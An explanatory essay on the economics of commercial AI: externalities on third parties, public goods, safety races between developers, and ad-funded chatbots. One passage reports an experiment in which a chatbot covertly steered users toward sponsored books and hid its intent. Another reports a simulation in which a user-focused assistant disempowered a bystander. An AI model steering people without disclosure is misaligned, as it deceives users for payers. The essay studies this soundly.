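# Whom privately built AI serves, and what market competition does to AI safety and ethics standards

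## The two claims and the economic ideas they rest on

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they build it to make money. Some sell subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, some rent their models to other businesses, and some offer free services paid for by advertisers. Critics make two claims. One is that AI built for sale serves whoever pays for it and can fail the other people it affects. The other is that competition pushes developers to drop safety and ethics standards they would otherwise keep.

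The two claims often appear together, but either could be true alone. A company that sold all the world's AI would have no rival pushing it to hurry. Its income would still come from its customers, though, so it would have little commercial reason to spend money protecting anyone else, and the claim about payers would apply in full. If twenty companies instead sold coding assistants whose only fault was that they sometimes deleted their owners' files, every harm would fall on a customer. Even so, if buyers could compare prices and release dates but not how carefully each company tested, the company that tested longest might lose sales, and all twenty might end up testing less.

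Eliminating competition would not ensure responsible development either. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect that a firm able to keep out every competitor would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its systems responsibly, though it would still have some. All three worked at the AI company OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

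The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, separates the two problems in a similar way. It describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Under a separate heading, it describes the pressure on firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, which may lose ground to faster, less careful competitors. The distinction matters in practice because an agreement among developers could ease the pressure to hurry without reducing the harm to third parties.

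### How much of AI companies build

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 "notable" AI models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities built five together, universities built one alone, and other kinds of organisation built two. The count has no separate category for government. OpenAI released the most models (19), followed by Google (12) and Alibaba (11).

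The figures come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model needs to pass only one of several tests. It can qualify because training it cost more than a million dollars, because more than a million people used it each month, because many researchers cited it, because it outperformed all earlier systems, or because it mattered to the history of the field. The tests for users and cost favour companies almost by definition, so 91.6% probably overstates companies' part in AI research as a whole. Different tests would probably not change the companies' share of the most capable systems much, since developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few universities could afford that.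 The label "industry" also describes only where a model's authors work, so the customer can still be a government.

### Four parties to one system

Suppose a supermarket chain receives six hundred applications for a warehouse manager job. It has licensed a program that ranks the applications, and a recruiter works down the ranking until there are ten people to interview. The software company that built the program is the *developer*. The supermarket chain is the *payer*, the party that buys or funds an AI system. The recruiter is the *user*, who works with the system day to day. The six hundred applicants are *affected third parties*: the program affects their lives, but they did not buy it, nobody asked whether they agreed to its use, and many will never learn that it read their applications.

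The chain wants a good manager at low cost, the recruiter wants a shortlist that will not cause embarrassment, and the applicants want a fair reading. The developer wants the chain to renew its licence, and only the chain decides whether to do so.

In other cases the roles merge or move. A chatbot subscriber is both payer and user. On a free social network, the advertisers are the payers and the people scrolling are the users. The developer's role can also split, since the firm selling the ranking program may have built it on a general model rented from a larger company. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, though they note that these could be different parties. They distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which its effects are also acceptable to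 the wider group it affects.

### Why markets usually serve buyers, and when they stop

Economists start from a fairly optimistic view of dealings between the supermarket chain and the software company. If the program keeps passing over good candidates, the chain can switch to a competitor's. Sellers therefore have to find out what buyers value and supply it at a price they will accept, and no central authority has to know anything about warehouse managers. CORE Econ's *Markets, efficiency, and public policy*, a unit in a free online economics textbook, gives the general result that a market works efficiently as long as its prices make buyers and sellers take into account all the effects of their choices on other people. An outcome is efficient in this sense if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome need not be fair, and it can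 leave people with little money very badly served.

The result requires competition in which no seller can dictate prices. Of the other conditions it depends on, three matter most for AI.

Buyers need to know what they are buying. Askell and colleagues explain that if customers can find out how dangerous a product is, they refuse it or pay less for it, so the danger costs the company money. If they cannot find out, the company can skimp on safety. Few buyers can inspect an AI system. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Buyers can still learn from experience, reviews and outside testers, but how much they can learn this way is one of the main points in dispute.

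Buyers also need contracts they can enforce. A promise that a system is accurate or secure is worth little if the buyer cannot show that the seller broke it or cannot get compensation.

The sale must also not affect outsiders. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, uses the common example of smoke from a factory. The factory's owner counts the cost of fuel and labour but not the neighbours' medical bills. Because the owner ignores part of the cost to society, the factory produces too much. Externalities can also be good. A company that pays for research adds to knowledge that others use for free, and because it cannot charge them, it does too little research.

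Korinek and Balwit say that an AI system creates an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. One of their examples is unfair discrimination against job applicants. They ask that someone weigh the harm to outsiders against the benefits, but they do not conclude that society should reduce every externality to zero. Most societies find it perfectly acceptable, for example, that a firm harmed by losing customers to a better product receives no compensation.

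Some harms fall on both buyers and outsiders, which makes the problem less severe. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger drivers as well as pedestrians, so a driver who insists on good brakes also protects pedestrians. The applicants in the supermarket case have less of this protection, because when the program rejects the best candidate, the chain loses much less than the candidate does.

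A *market failure* is a case in which voluntary trade leaves people worse off, taken together, than another feasible arrangement would. In an invented example, a fault in the ranking program forces every applicant to type in a whole work history by hand. Repairing it would cost the developer $10,000. The repair would save applicants time worth $50,000 to them, and it would be worth $2,000 to employers, who lose a few impatient candidates. Employers, who are the developer's customers, will not pay $10,000 for something worth $2,000 to them, so the fault stays. The developer and its customers have each behaved sensibly, but everyone together is $42,000 worse off than if the fault had been repaired.

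In principle, the applicants could pay for the repair themselves. Helbling recounts Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people affected by an externality can sometimes resolve it by bargaining. That requires clear property rights, cheap negotiation, and no party that knows much more than the others. Thousands of strangers with a few dollars each at stake, most of them unaware of the program, meet none of these requirements. The older remedy, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, is to tax whoever causes the harm an amount equal to the harm.

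### Public goods and collective action problems

A *public good* is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example and also includes scientific ideas, at least when no patent protects them.

Much safety research fits this description. Once someone has published a method for testing whether a model will help a stranger build a weapon, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. A low risk of catastrophe fits even better. If careful work by one developer prevents a disaster, it also protects that developer's rivals, their customers, and people who have never used a computer, and the developer can't charge them for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares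 this low risk to a stable climate and draws the usual conclusion that markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research needs funding up front. In AI as in other sciences, public grants are the usual way to fund research that has high upfront costs and benefits many people who don't pay for it.

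The "public good" label has limits, some of which Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and when one laboratory is using them, others can't. Some safety techniques also make a system more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them secret. And much of what developers call safety is not a public good. If a business chatbot reliably keeps a client's files confidential, the client benefits and the seller can charge for it. The public-goods argument is strong for shared knowledge and for disasters that would hit everyone, but much weaker for features that protect the paying customer.

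Public goods tempt people to let others pay, and a numerical game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how strong that temptation can be. The game can be adapted to two AI developers. Suppose a safety test would cost 150 to create, and each developer would gain 100 from having it. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that one loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. A developer that doesn't pay therefore gets 100 instead of 25 if the other pays, and zero instead of a loss of 50 if the other doesn't. Not paying is better in both cases, so neither pays, and each misses a gain of 25.

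This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off if they all do it. Such problems are not always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which the companies would like to end but which benefits their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent companies from solving that kind of problem among themselves.

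The claim about payers rests mainly on externalities, and a developer whose product harms outsiders may be content with the situation. The claim about competition largely describes a collective action problem, in which developers would prefer to be more careful if the others were too, but any that went first would fall behind. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races.

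### Where the views part

Writers take four views of these claims. Some hold that AI built for sale will favour those who pay over everyone else, whatever its makers intend. Others emphasise competition, and think that even well-meaning developers will cut back on safety when rivals press them. A third group disagrees with both and argues that markets reward safe and ethical AI, because customers, employees, insurers and courts punish careless companies. A fourth doubts that private ownership causes these problems, since a government laboratory or a charity might build systems with the same faults under pressures of its own.

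Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether buyers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, how much of the harm falls on people outside the sale, and what a developer with no shareholders would do differently. Much also depends on the value of speed. Askell and colleagues assume that the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, but they admit that this may be false, in which case developers have less reason to race.

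It is not even settled whether competition raises or lowers investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. A product firm could invest more than the level that maximises industry profit and still invest less than people outside the sale would want.

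## The case that AI built for sale serves those who pay for it

An AI system can harm outsiders while doing exactly what its owner asked. People who argue that commercial AI serves whoever pays for it start from this possibility, so their case does not depend on careless developers or faulty products, and it may get stronger as the products improve.

### Doing what the operator wants

Direct alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, depends only on the operator's goals, whereas social alignment also takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their invented examples, Ted wants a program that screens CVs without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program relies on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another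 example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and he leaves it running after he learns that it is making politics much more polarised. The model achieved the goal Mark gave it, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a second version of Mark's story, the polarisation dismays him. The software and the damage are the same, but this is a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the model a narrower goal than the one he had.

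Whether better engineering helps outsiders therefore depends on what the operator cares about. An operator has to work out what they want and convey it to the system, and the system has to carry it out. Progress on any of these steps helps the applicants Ted's program treated unfairly, because Ted wants them to get a fair reading. Mark, who is indifferent, would use the same progress to hold people's attention more effectively, and if that is what polarises them, they would become more polarised.

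An AI system can leave an outsider worse off and still meet this standard. Korinek and Balwit's ideal is a society that can rank every option and runs the AI system itself. They concede that this is out of reach, partly because Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method short of dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. They therefore count a system as socially misaligned only when it does something that society generally agrees it should not. Active discrimination against minorities meets that test, but a system that displaces some jobs while creating a great deal of value may well be worth having. So the complaint that a system serves whoever pays for it is strongest when nearly everyone would call the harm wrong.

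Jonker (2023) argued that AI safety research had left out social alignment, even though well-aligned systems also affect society. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show how a helpful system can get in other people's way. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, then got a new goal elsewhere. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way, and its training rewarded it only for helping the user.

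The researchers measured each player's *empowerment*, meaning how much the player's own moves affect the state of the grid three moves later (formally, the mutual information between the player's actions and that later state). By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over a whole run is lower than it would be with an assistant that moves at random. The most powerful assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three moves. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of the generated layouts when it learned to infer the user's goal and pursue it, and in 27% when it learned to keep the user's options open instead. Assistants with other powers and training fell between these figures. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-seeking assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

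They also trained an assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, and tested it in 106 layouts where a user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned fewer points. These results come from a 25-square grid and may not carry over to an office or a hospital, and losing influence is not always a harm. Still, the lost points suggest that a seller that protects bystanders may have to offer its customer a slightly worse product.

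### Whose objectives count

Korinek and Balwit separate the operator from everyone else. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives a more detailed account based on the economic idea of a principal who hands a task to an agent. In this account, a system can go wrong along three axes: "objectives", when it pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal; "information", when people cannot see or check what it does; and "principals", when it serves some people's goals at the expense of others'. Fixing one fault does not fix the rest, so an accurate and transparent system could still work for the wrong people.

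LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police forces say they want less crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Arrest records reflect where police have been more than where crime happens. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the software sends more patrols there, which leads to still more arrests. Residents of those districts are affected most and have the least ability to correct the software.

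LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The paper contrasts "shareholders" with "stakeholders", using "shareholders" much more broadly than usual to include regulators and end users as well as developers and companies. The stakeholders are the people a system affects. This division fits poorly with the claim that AI serves those who pay for it, since it groups someone using a free chatbot with the company that sells the ads they see. The claim fits better with LaCroix's point that affected people often cannot inspect a model, challenge its decisions or influence what it optimises.

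LaCroix expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and reach more people, though this is a structural argument, not a proof. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a contrasting case because its goal was narrow and easy to state formally, and few people had a direct stake in how it pursued that goal.

### From the buyer's specification to the outsider's complaint

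Suppose a health insurer buys a program to decide which claims to pay. The insurer defines success as quick decisions, few payments for treatments its policies do not cover, and few appeals. Its staff need not be callous to want these things, since claims managers have to answer for them.

The developer then turns the insurer's wishes into tests, which might measure how fast the program works and how often it agrees with the insurer's own staff. If the staff were too strict in the past, a program that copies them will score well. LaCroix notes that a model cannot distinguish a stand-in measure from the task it represents, so the developer will get more of whatever the tests measure.

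After the sale, a patient whose claim the program wrongly refused may phone the insurer. The call takes up staff time, and if there are enough calls, the developer may hear about them. But neither company pays for the weeks the patient spends waiting for an operation. Korinek and Balwit point out that an operator may not know about such harm and may have too little incentive to find out.

Patients also have no contract with the developer, so they cannot withhold payment or cancel a licence. They are better off than job applicants in one respect, because they have a contract with the insurer. They can appeal, and some can switch insurers, although that is harder if an employer chose the policy.

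AI agents, which carry out tasks such as placing orders, can also affect people who had no part in authorising them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose orders affect the supplier, its competitors and possibly the safety of workers. If the agent misreads a web page, it may place forty bad orders before anyone looks, where a clerk would place one. Blame is also hard to assign, because the web page, the model, the permission to buy and the lack of review all contributed to the error.

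The law, model training and developers' norms all limit what buyers can get AI to do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that a user's authority over an agent never overrides the law. It also argues that an agent with a harmless objective is increasingly unlikely to carry out a plan that overtly hurts someone, because developers train models to avoid that. Korinek and Balwit add that informal norms among developers restrain what companies build. These checks work best against harm that is easy to recognise. They may miss a claims program that is wrong 3% of the time, because it does nothing overtly harmful in any single case and its designers may consider it a success.

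### What the insurer saves and what patients lose

Invented figures can illustrate how large the gap can be. The insurer's current tool wrongly denies 300 of 10,000 claims a year. A better tool would wrongly deny 100 but cost $100,000 a year more. Each wrongful denial costs the insurer an average of $200 in appeals and causes the patient $2,000 in harm from delayed care.

| Yearly effect of buying the better tool | Insurer | Patients | Together |
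|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | −$100,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Fewer appeals | +$40,000 | $0 | +$40,000 |
| Less harm from delayed care | $0 | +$400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Net effect | −$60,000 | +$400,000 | +$340,000 |

The better tool would prevent 200 wrongful denials, saving the insurer $40,000. The insurer declines it because the tool costs $100,000 more, even though everyone together would save $440,000. The insurer's incentive also depends on how many patients appeal. If half as many did, each wrongful denial would cost the insurer $100 on average instead of $200, and the better tool would save it only $20,000.

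The insurer would break even if it were charged $300 for each wrongful denial. Preventing 200 of them would then save it $60,000 in charges and $40,000 in appeals, which equals the $100,000 extra price.

That calculation leaves out the money the insurer keeps when it wrongly denies a claim and the patient does not win on appeal. Suppose this averages $1,000 per wrongful denial, and patients eventually get the treatment at their own expense. The money only moves from patients to the insurer, so the net gain to everyone together is still $340,000. But the insurer would have to pay another $200,000 in claims if it used the better tool, which raises the break-even charge from $300 to $1,300. With any smaller charge, the worse tool is still more profitable.

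The break-even charge would also be too low to make the insurer buy some worthwhile improvements. Suppose an even better tool could prevent the last 100 wrongful denials for another $150,000 a year. It would save everyone affected a total of $220,000, so it would be worth buying. Under the break-even charge, it would be worth only $50,000 to the insurer, which would refuse. Pigou's remedy is a charge equal to the whole harm, here $2,000 per wrongful denial for the delayed care plus whatever the insurer withheld. That would lead the insurer to buy both improvements. Korinek and Balwit prefer such taxes to bans where an activity is useful but causes harm, and they note that the revenue can go to the people harmed. Legal liability could have a similar effect if enough patients sued.

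### Could the patients strike a bargain?

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to economists' habit of proposing such charges. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the patients imposes a cost on the insurer, and that the aim should be whichever arrangement produces the most value overall. He said the parties would find that arrangement themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

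His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two animals destroy $3 worth of crops a year, and three destroy $6 worth. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third animal costs him an extra $3. If he owes nothing, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps the third animal only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs, so the herd ends up the same size whether or not the law makes him pay for the damage.

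The patients and the insurer could also both gain from a deal. Leaving aside the withheld payments, the insurer would need $60,000 to make switching worthwhile. If 10,000 patients file one claim each, that is $6 per patient, and the better tool would spare each an average of $40 in expected harm. With the withheld payments included, the insurer would need $26 per patient, and each would gain $60 on average. If they could bargain freely, the patients would pay the insurer to switch to the better tool.

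But bargaining takes work, as Coase emphasised. Someone has to find the people to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Patients would have trouble with almost all of this. Before the insurer handles their claims, none of them knows who will be among the 300. Each faces a 3% risk, which is hardly worth organising over, and anyone who refuses to contribute still benefits if the others pay. Afterwards, the 300 have a strong reason to act, but they are scattered and do not know one another, and the insurer has already chosen its tool.

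Patients also cannot see how the tool works. A patient holding a denial letter may be unable to tell a mistake from a correct reading of the policy, let alone estimate how often the tool makes mistakes. Even patients who had paid for a better tool could not easily check that the insurer was using it. Asking them to pay may also be unfair, because the policy they bought already obliges the insurer to pay valid claims.

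An intermediary could solve part of the problem. An employer that buys insurance for 5,000 staff can negotiate as a single customer, and it could demand a limit on wrongful denials and the right to audit the insurer's decisions. Whether it would do so depends on how much it values its employees' health relative to lower premiums.

Coase did not expect private bargains to solve cases like this. He wrote that government regulation may well improve matters when smoke affects a large number of people. He also warned that regulators are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors to keep them efficient, and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest option. That warning also applies to the insurer's case. The better tool is worth $340,000 a year to everyone combined, so if identifying wrongful denials and collecting the charge cost more than that, people as a whole would be better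 off with the worse tool.

### When advertisers pay

A chatbot company can offer terms to its users much more easily than an insurer can negotiate with scattered patients. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes an arrangement similar to a Coasean bargain. Ads appear on the Free and low-cost Go plans. People who dislike them can pay for a higher plan, or use the Free plan without ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

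Most ChatGPT users are not subscribers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users. By October 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after the ads launched. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay to use its models.

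When advertisers pay, they help define success, and users' interests may be left out. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes advertisers as wanting clicks and a return on their spending, users as wanting good answers, and the platform as wanting as much revenue as it can get without driving users away. The platform therefore has a reason to protect users mainly from faults that would make them leave, and it has no such reason when an answer steers someone towards a sponsored product without their ever noticing.

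People often do not notice when a chatbot steers them toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. Of the people shown ordinary search placement, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that actively promoted those books. "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

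However, steering people does not necessarily harm them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the experiment also gave people a choice between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and that the chatbot group did not value their books significantly less. Users can also protect themselves, but only if they suspect steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for a comparison table removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though it did not work when the sponsored products were harmful.

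OpenAI lists "answer independence" among its advertising principles, so its ads are not supposed to work like the persuasive chatbot in the experiment. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is good evidence that visible ads have not put users off, but trust measures could not detect steering that users fail to notice. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly objects that without access to the training data, users cannot check whether a company has tilted its answers towards a product.

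Advertising also funds services that users value. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) compares a platform funded by both ads and subscriptions with one funded by subscriptions alone. In its model, some people on the plan with the most ads gain from the mixed system, while people who pay for plans with fewer ads or none lose. The mixed system therefore does not always favour those who pay.

Anthropic, a rival developer, accepts much of the case against advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in conversation longer than they need. Anthropic earns its money from business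 contracts and subscriptions, so it is also defending its own business model, and it acknowledges that other companies might reasonably choose differently. Its argument concerns the person using the assistant, and the patients would be no better protected if the insurer rented the model behind its claims tool from a company with no advertisers.

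## The case that competition pushes AI developers to cut safety

Even a developer that wants to protect outsiders may be at a disadvantage against its rivals if it is cautious. A small game with invented payoffs shows why. Two firms are building similar AI models. Each can be hasty or careful, and being careful means testing for months and holding back a model that fails. Higher payoffs are better for the firm.

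| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| Firm A is hasty | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets a payoff of 6 from being careful and 8 from being hasty, because haste lets it reach customers first. If B is hasty, A gets 2 from being careful and 3 from being hasty. Haste gives A more in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both firms hurry and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both being careful. This can happen even if the firms care about safety, because the payoffs can include anything their owners care about, and the result holds as long as the numbers keep the same order.

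If haste carries a penalty above 2, each firm does best by being careful, whatever the other does. Against a careful rival, a hasty firm gets 8 minus the penalty, which is less than the 6 it would get by being careful. Against a hasty rival, a penalty above 1 is enough to make being careful the better choice. Both firms are therefore careful, both get 6, and neither incurs the penalty. A penalty of 1.5 would work less well, because each firm would want to be careful if the other hurried but would still want to hurry if the other was careful.

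The firms might also restrain each other without a regulator if they play the game every year. Suppose each threatens to be hasty permanently if the other is ever hasty. A firm that is hasty first then gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later year, so it stays careful if it values next year's income at 40% or more of this year's. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

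Many experts take this kind of race seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. "Competitive dynamics", which includes races between states as well as companies, was among the five rated most severe. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. These estimates are opinions and don't explain how a race would cause the harm, which researchers have tried to work out with formal models.

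### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

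Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one considers cutting its level by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and enmity, *e*, measures how much the team minds a rival's success. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the teams stop cutting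 there. If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

The table shows the probability of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give when µ is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution adds as much to a team's score as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
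| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams or more enmity between them makes disaster more likely. A higher µ makes it less likely, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk, because it gives teams reasons to cut safety that they wouldn't otherwise have. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead.

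As an exception to the general rule, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

On average, the teams gain nothing from the added danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that each firm has the same chance of winning when averaged over capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team wins half the time whether both choose complete safety or both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both cut safety to 0.5, each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

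### When being careful requires cooperation

Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has a finish line like this one. It may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. They also believe many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, and so have something to gain from cooperating.

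They list five conditions that make cooperation likelier. One is trust, and the other four match the numbers in the two-firm game: firms gain a lot if all are careful (the 6), a careful firm loses little to a hasty rival (the 2), a hasty firm gains little from a careful one (the 8), and everyone suffers if all are hasty (the 3).

Trust alone would not help in the original game, because a firm certain that its rival would be careful would still earn more by hurrying (8 rather than 6). Trust would help if the 8 were a 5. Each firm would then prefer to be careful if the other was careful (6 against 5) and hasty if the other was hasty (3 against 2). A firm would do better by being careful if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful. Two firms with these payoffs could end up at 6 each or at 3 each, depending on what they expected of each other.

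Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. They call it a kind of worst case, because other motives usually favour responsible development, and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

### How much racing might speed up development

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of a race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, which gets 5%. Each lab chooses a share for capability research and keeps it constant throughout the period.

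A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the future value of all of them. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. But slower progress also means the labs spend longer with models that are already dangerous. Delay therefore makes the labs safer only if the added research reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it, as it does in Gan's main scenario. If delay produced no new safety knowledge, neither racing labs nor an industry-wide rule would slow progress.

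If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth three times what each lab would have anyway. A lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive at the same time.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
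| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the single research share that would maximise the three labs' combined payoff. Even a share of 0.06% would not halt research completely, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months and a tiny fraction of it eventually becomes large.

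Gan explains the gap between 18 and 69 months by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the industry's cumulative danger before a lab will accept it. The required reduction is 0.25 percentage points under the common rule, which covers the cost of getting paid later, and about 8.3 points for a racing lab.

One is an externality among the labs. Each lab bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the rest threatens its rivals' businesses. It will therefore wait a month only if doing so reduces the industry's danger by at least 0.75 points, three times the reduction it would require if it bore all the danger itself.

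The other force is competition for the prize. A month's lead raises a lab's chance of winning by an amount worth 2.5 points to the lab. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, this gain also has three times the effect, adding 7.5 points. For the industry as a whole, the effort is wasted, since one of the labs will win the prize however fast they go.

The contest and the externality multiply each other, so there is no single measure of how much each contributes. If speed no longer affected the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each lab instead counted all the danger it created, the probability would fall to 33%, leaving only 39% of the improvement to the contest. The average of these two estimates of the contest's share is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead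 of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

More labs make the race faster because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that adding a lab creates no danger of its own. If each new lab adds danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

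Restraint by one lab lowers the probability of catastrophe much less than a rule binding all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the rule would bring.

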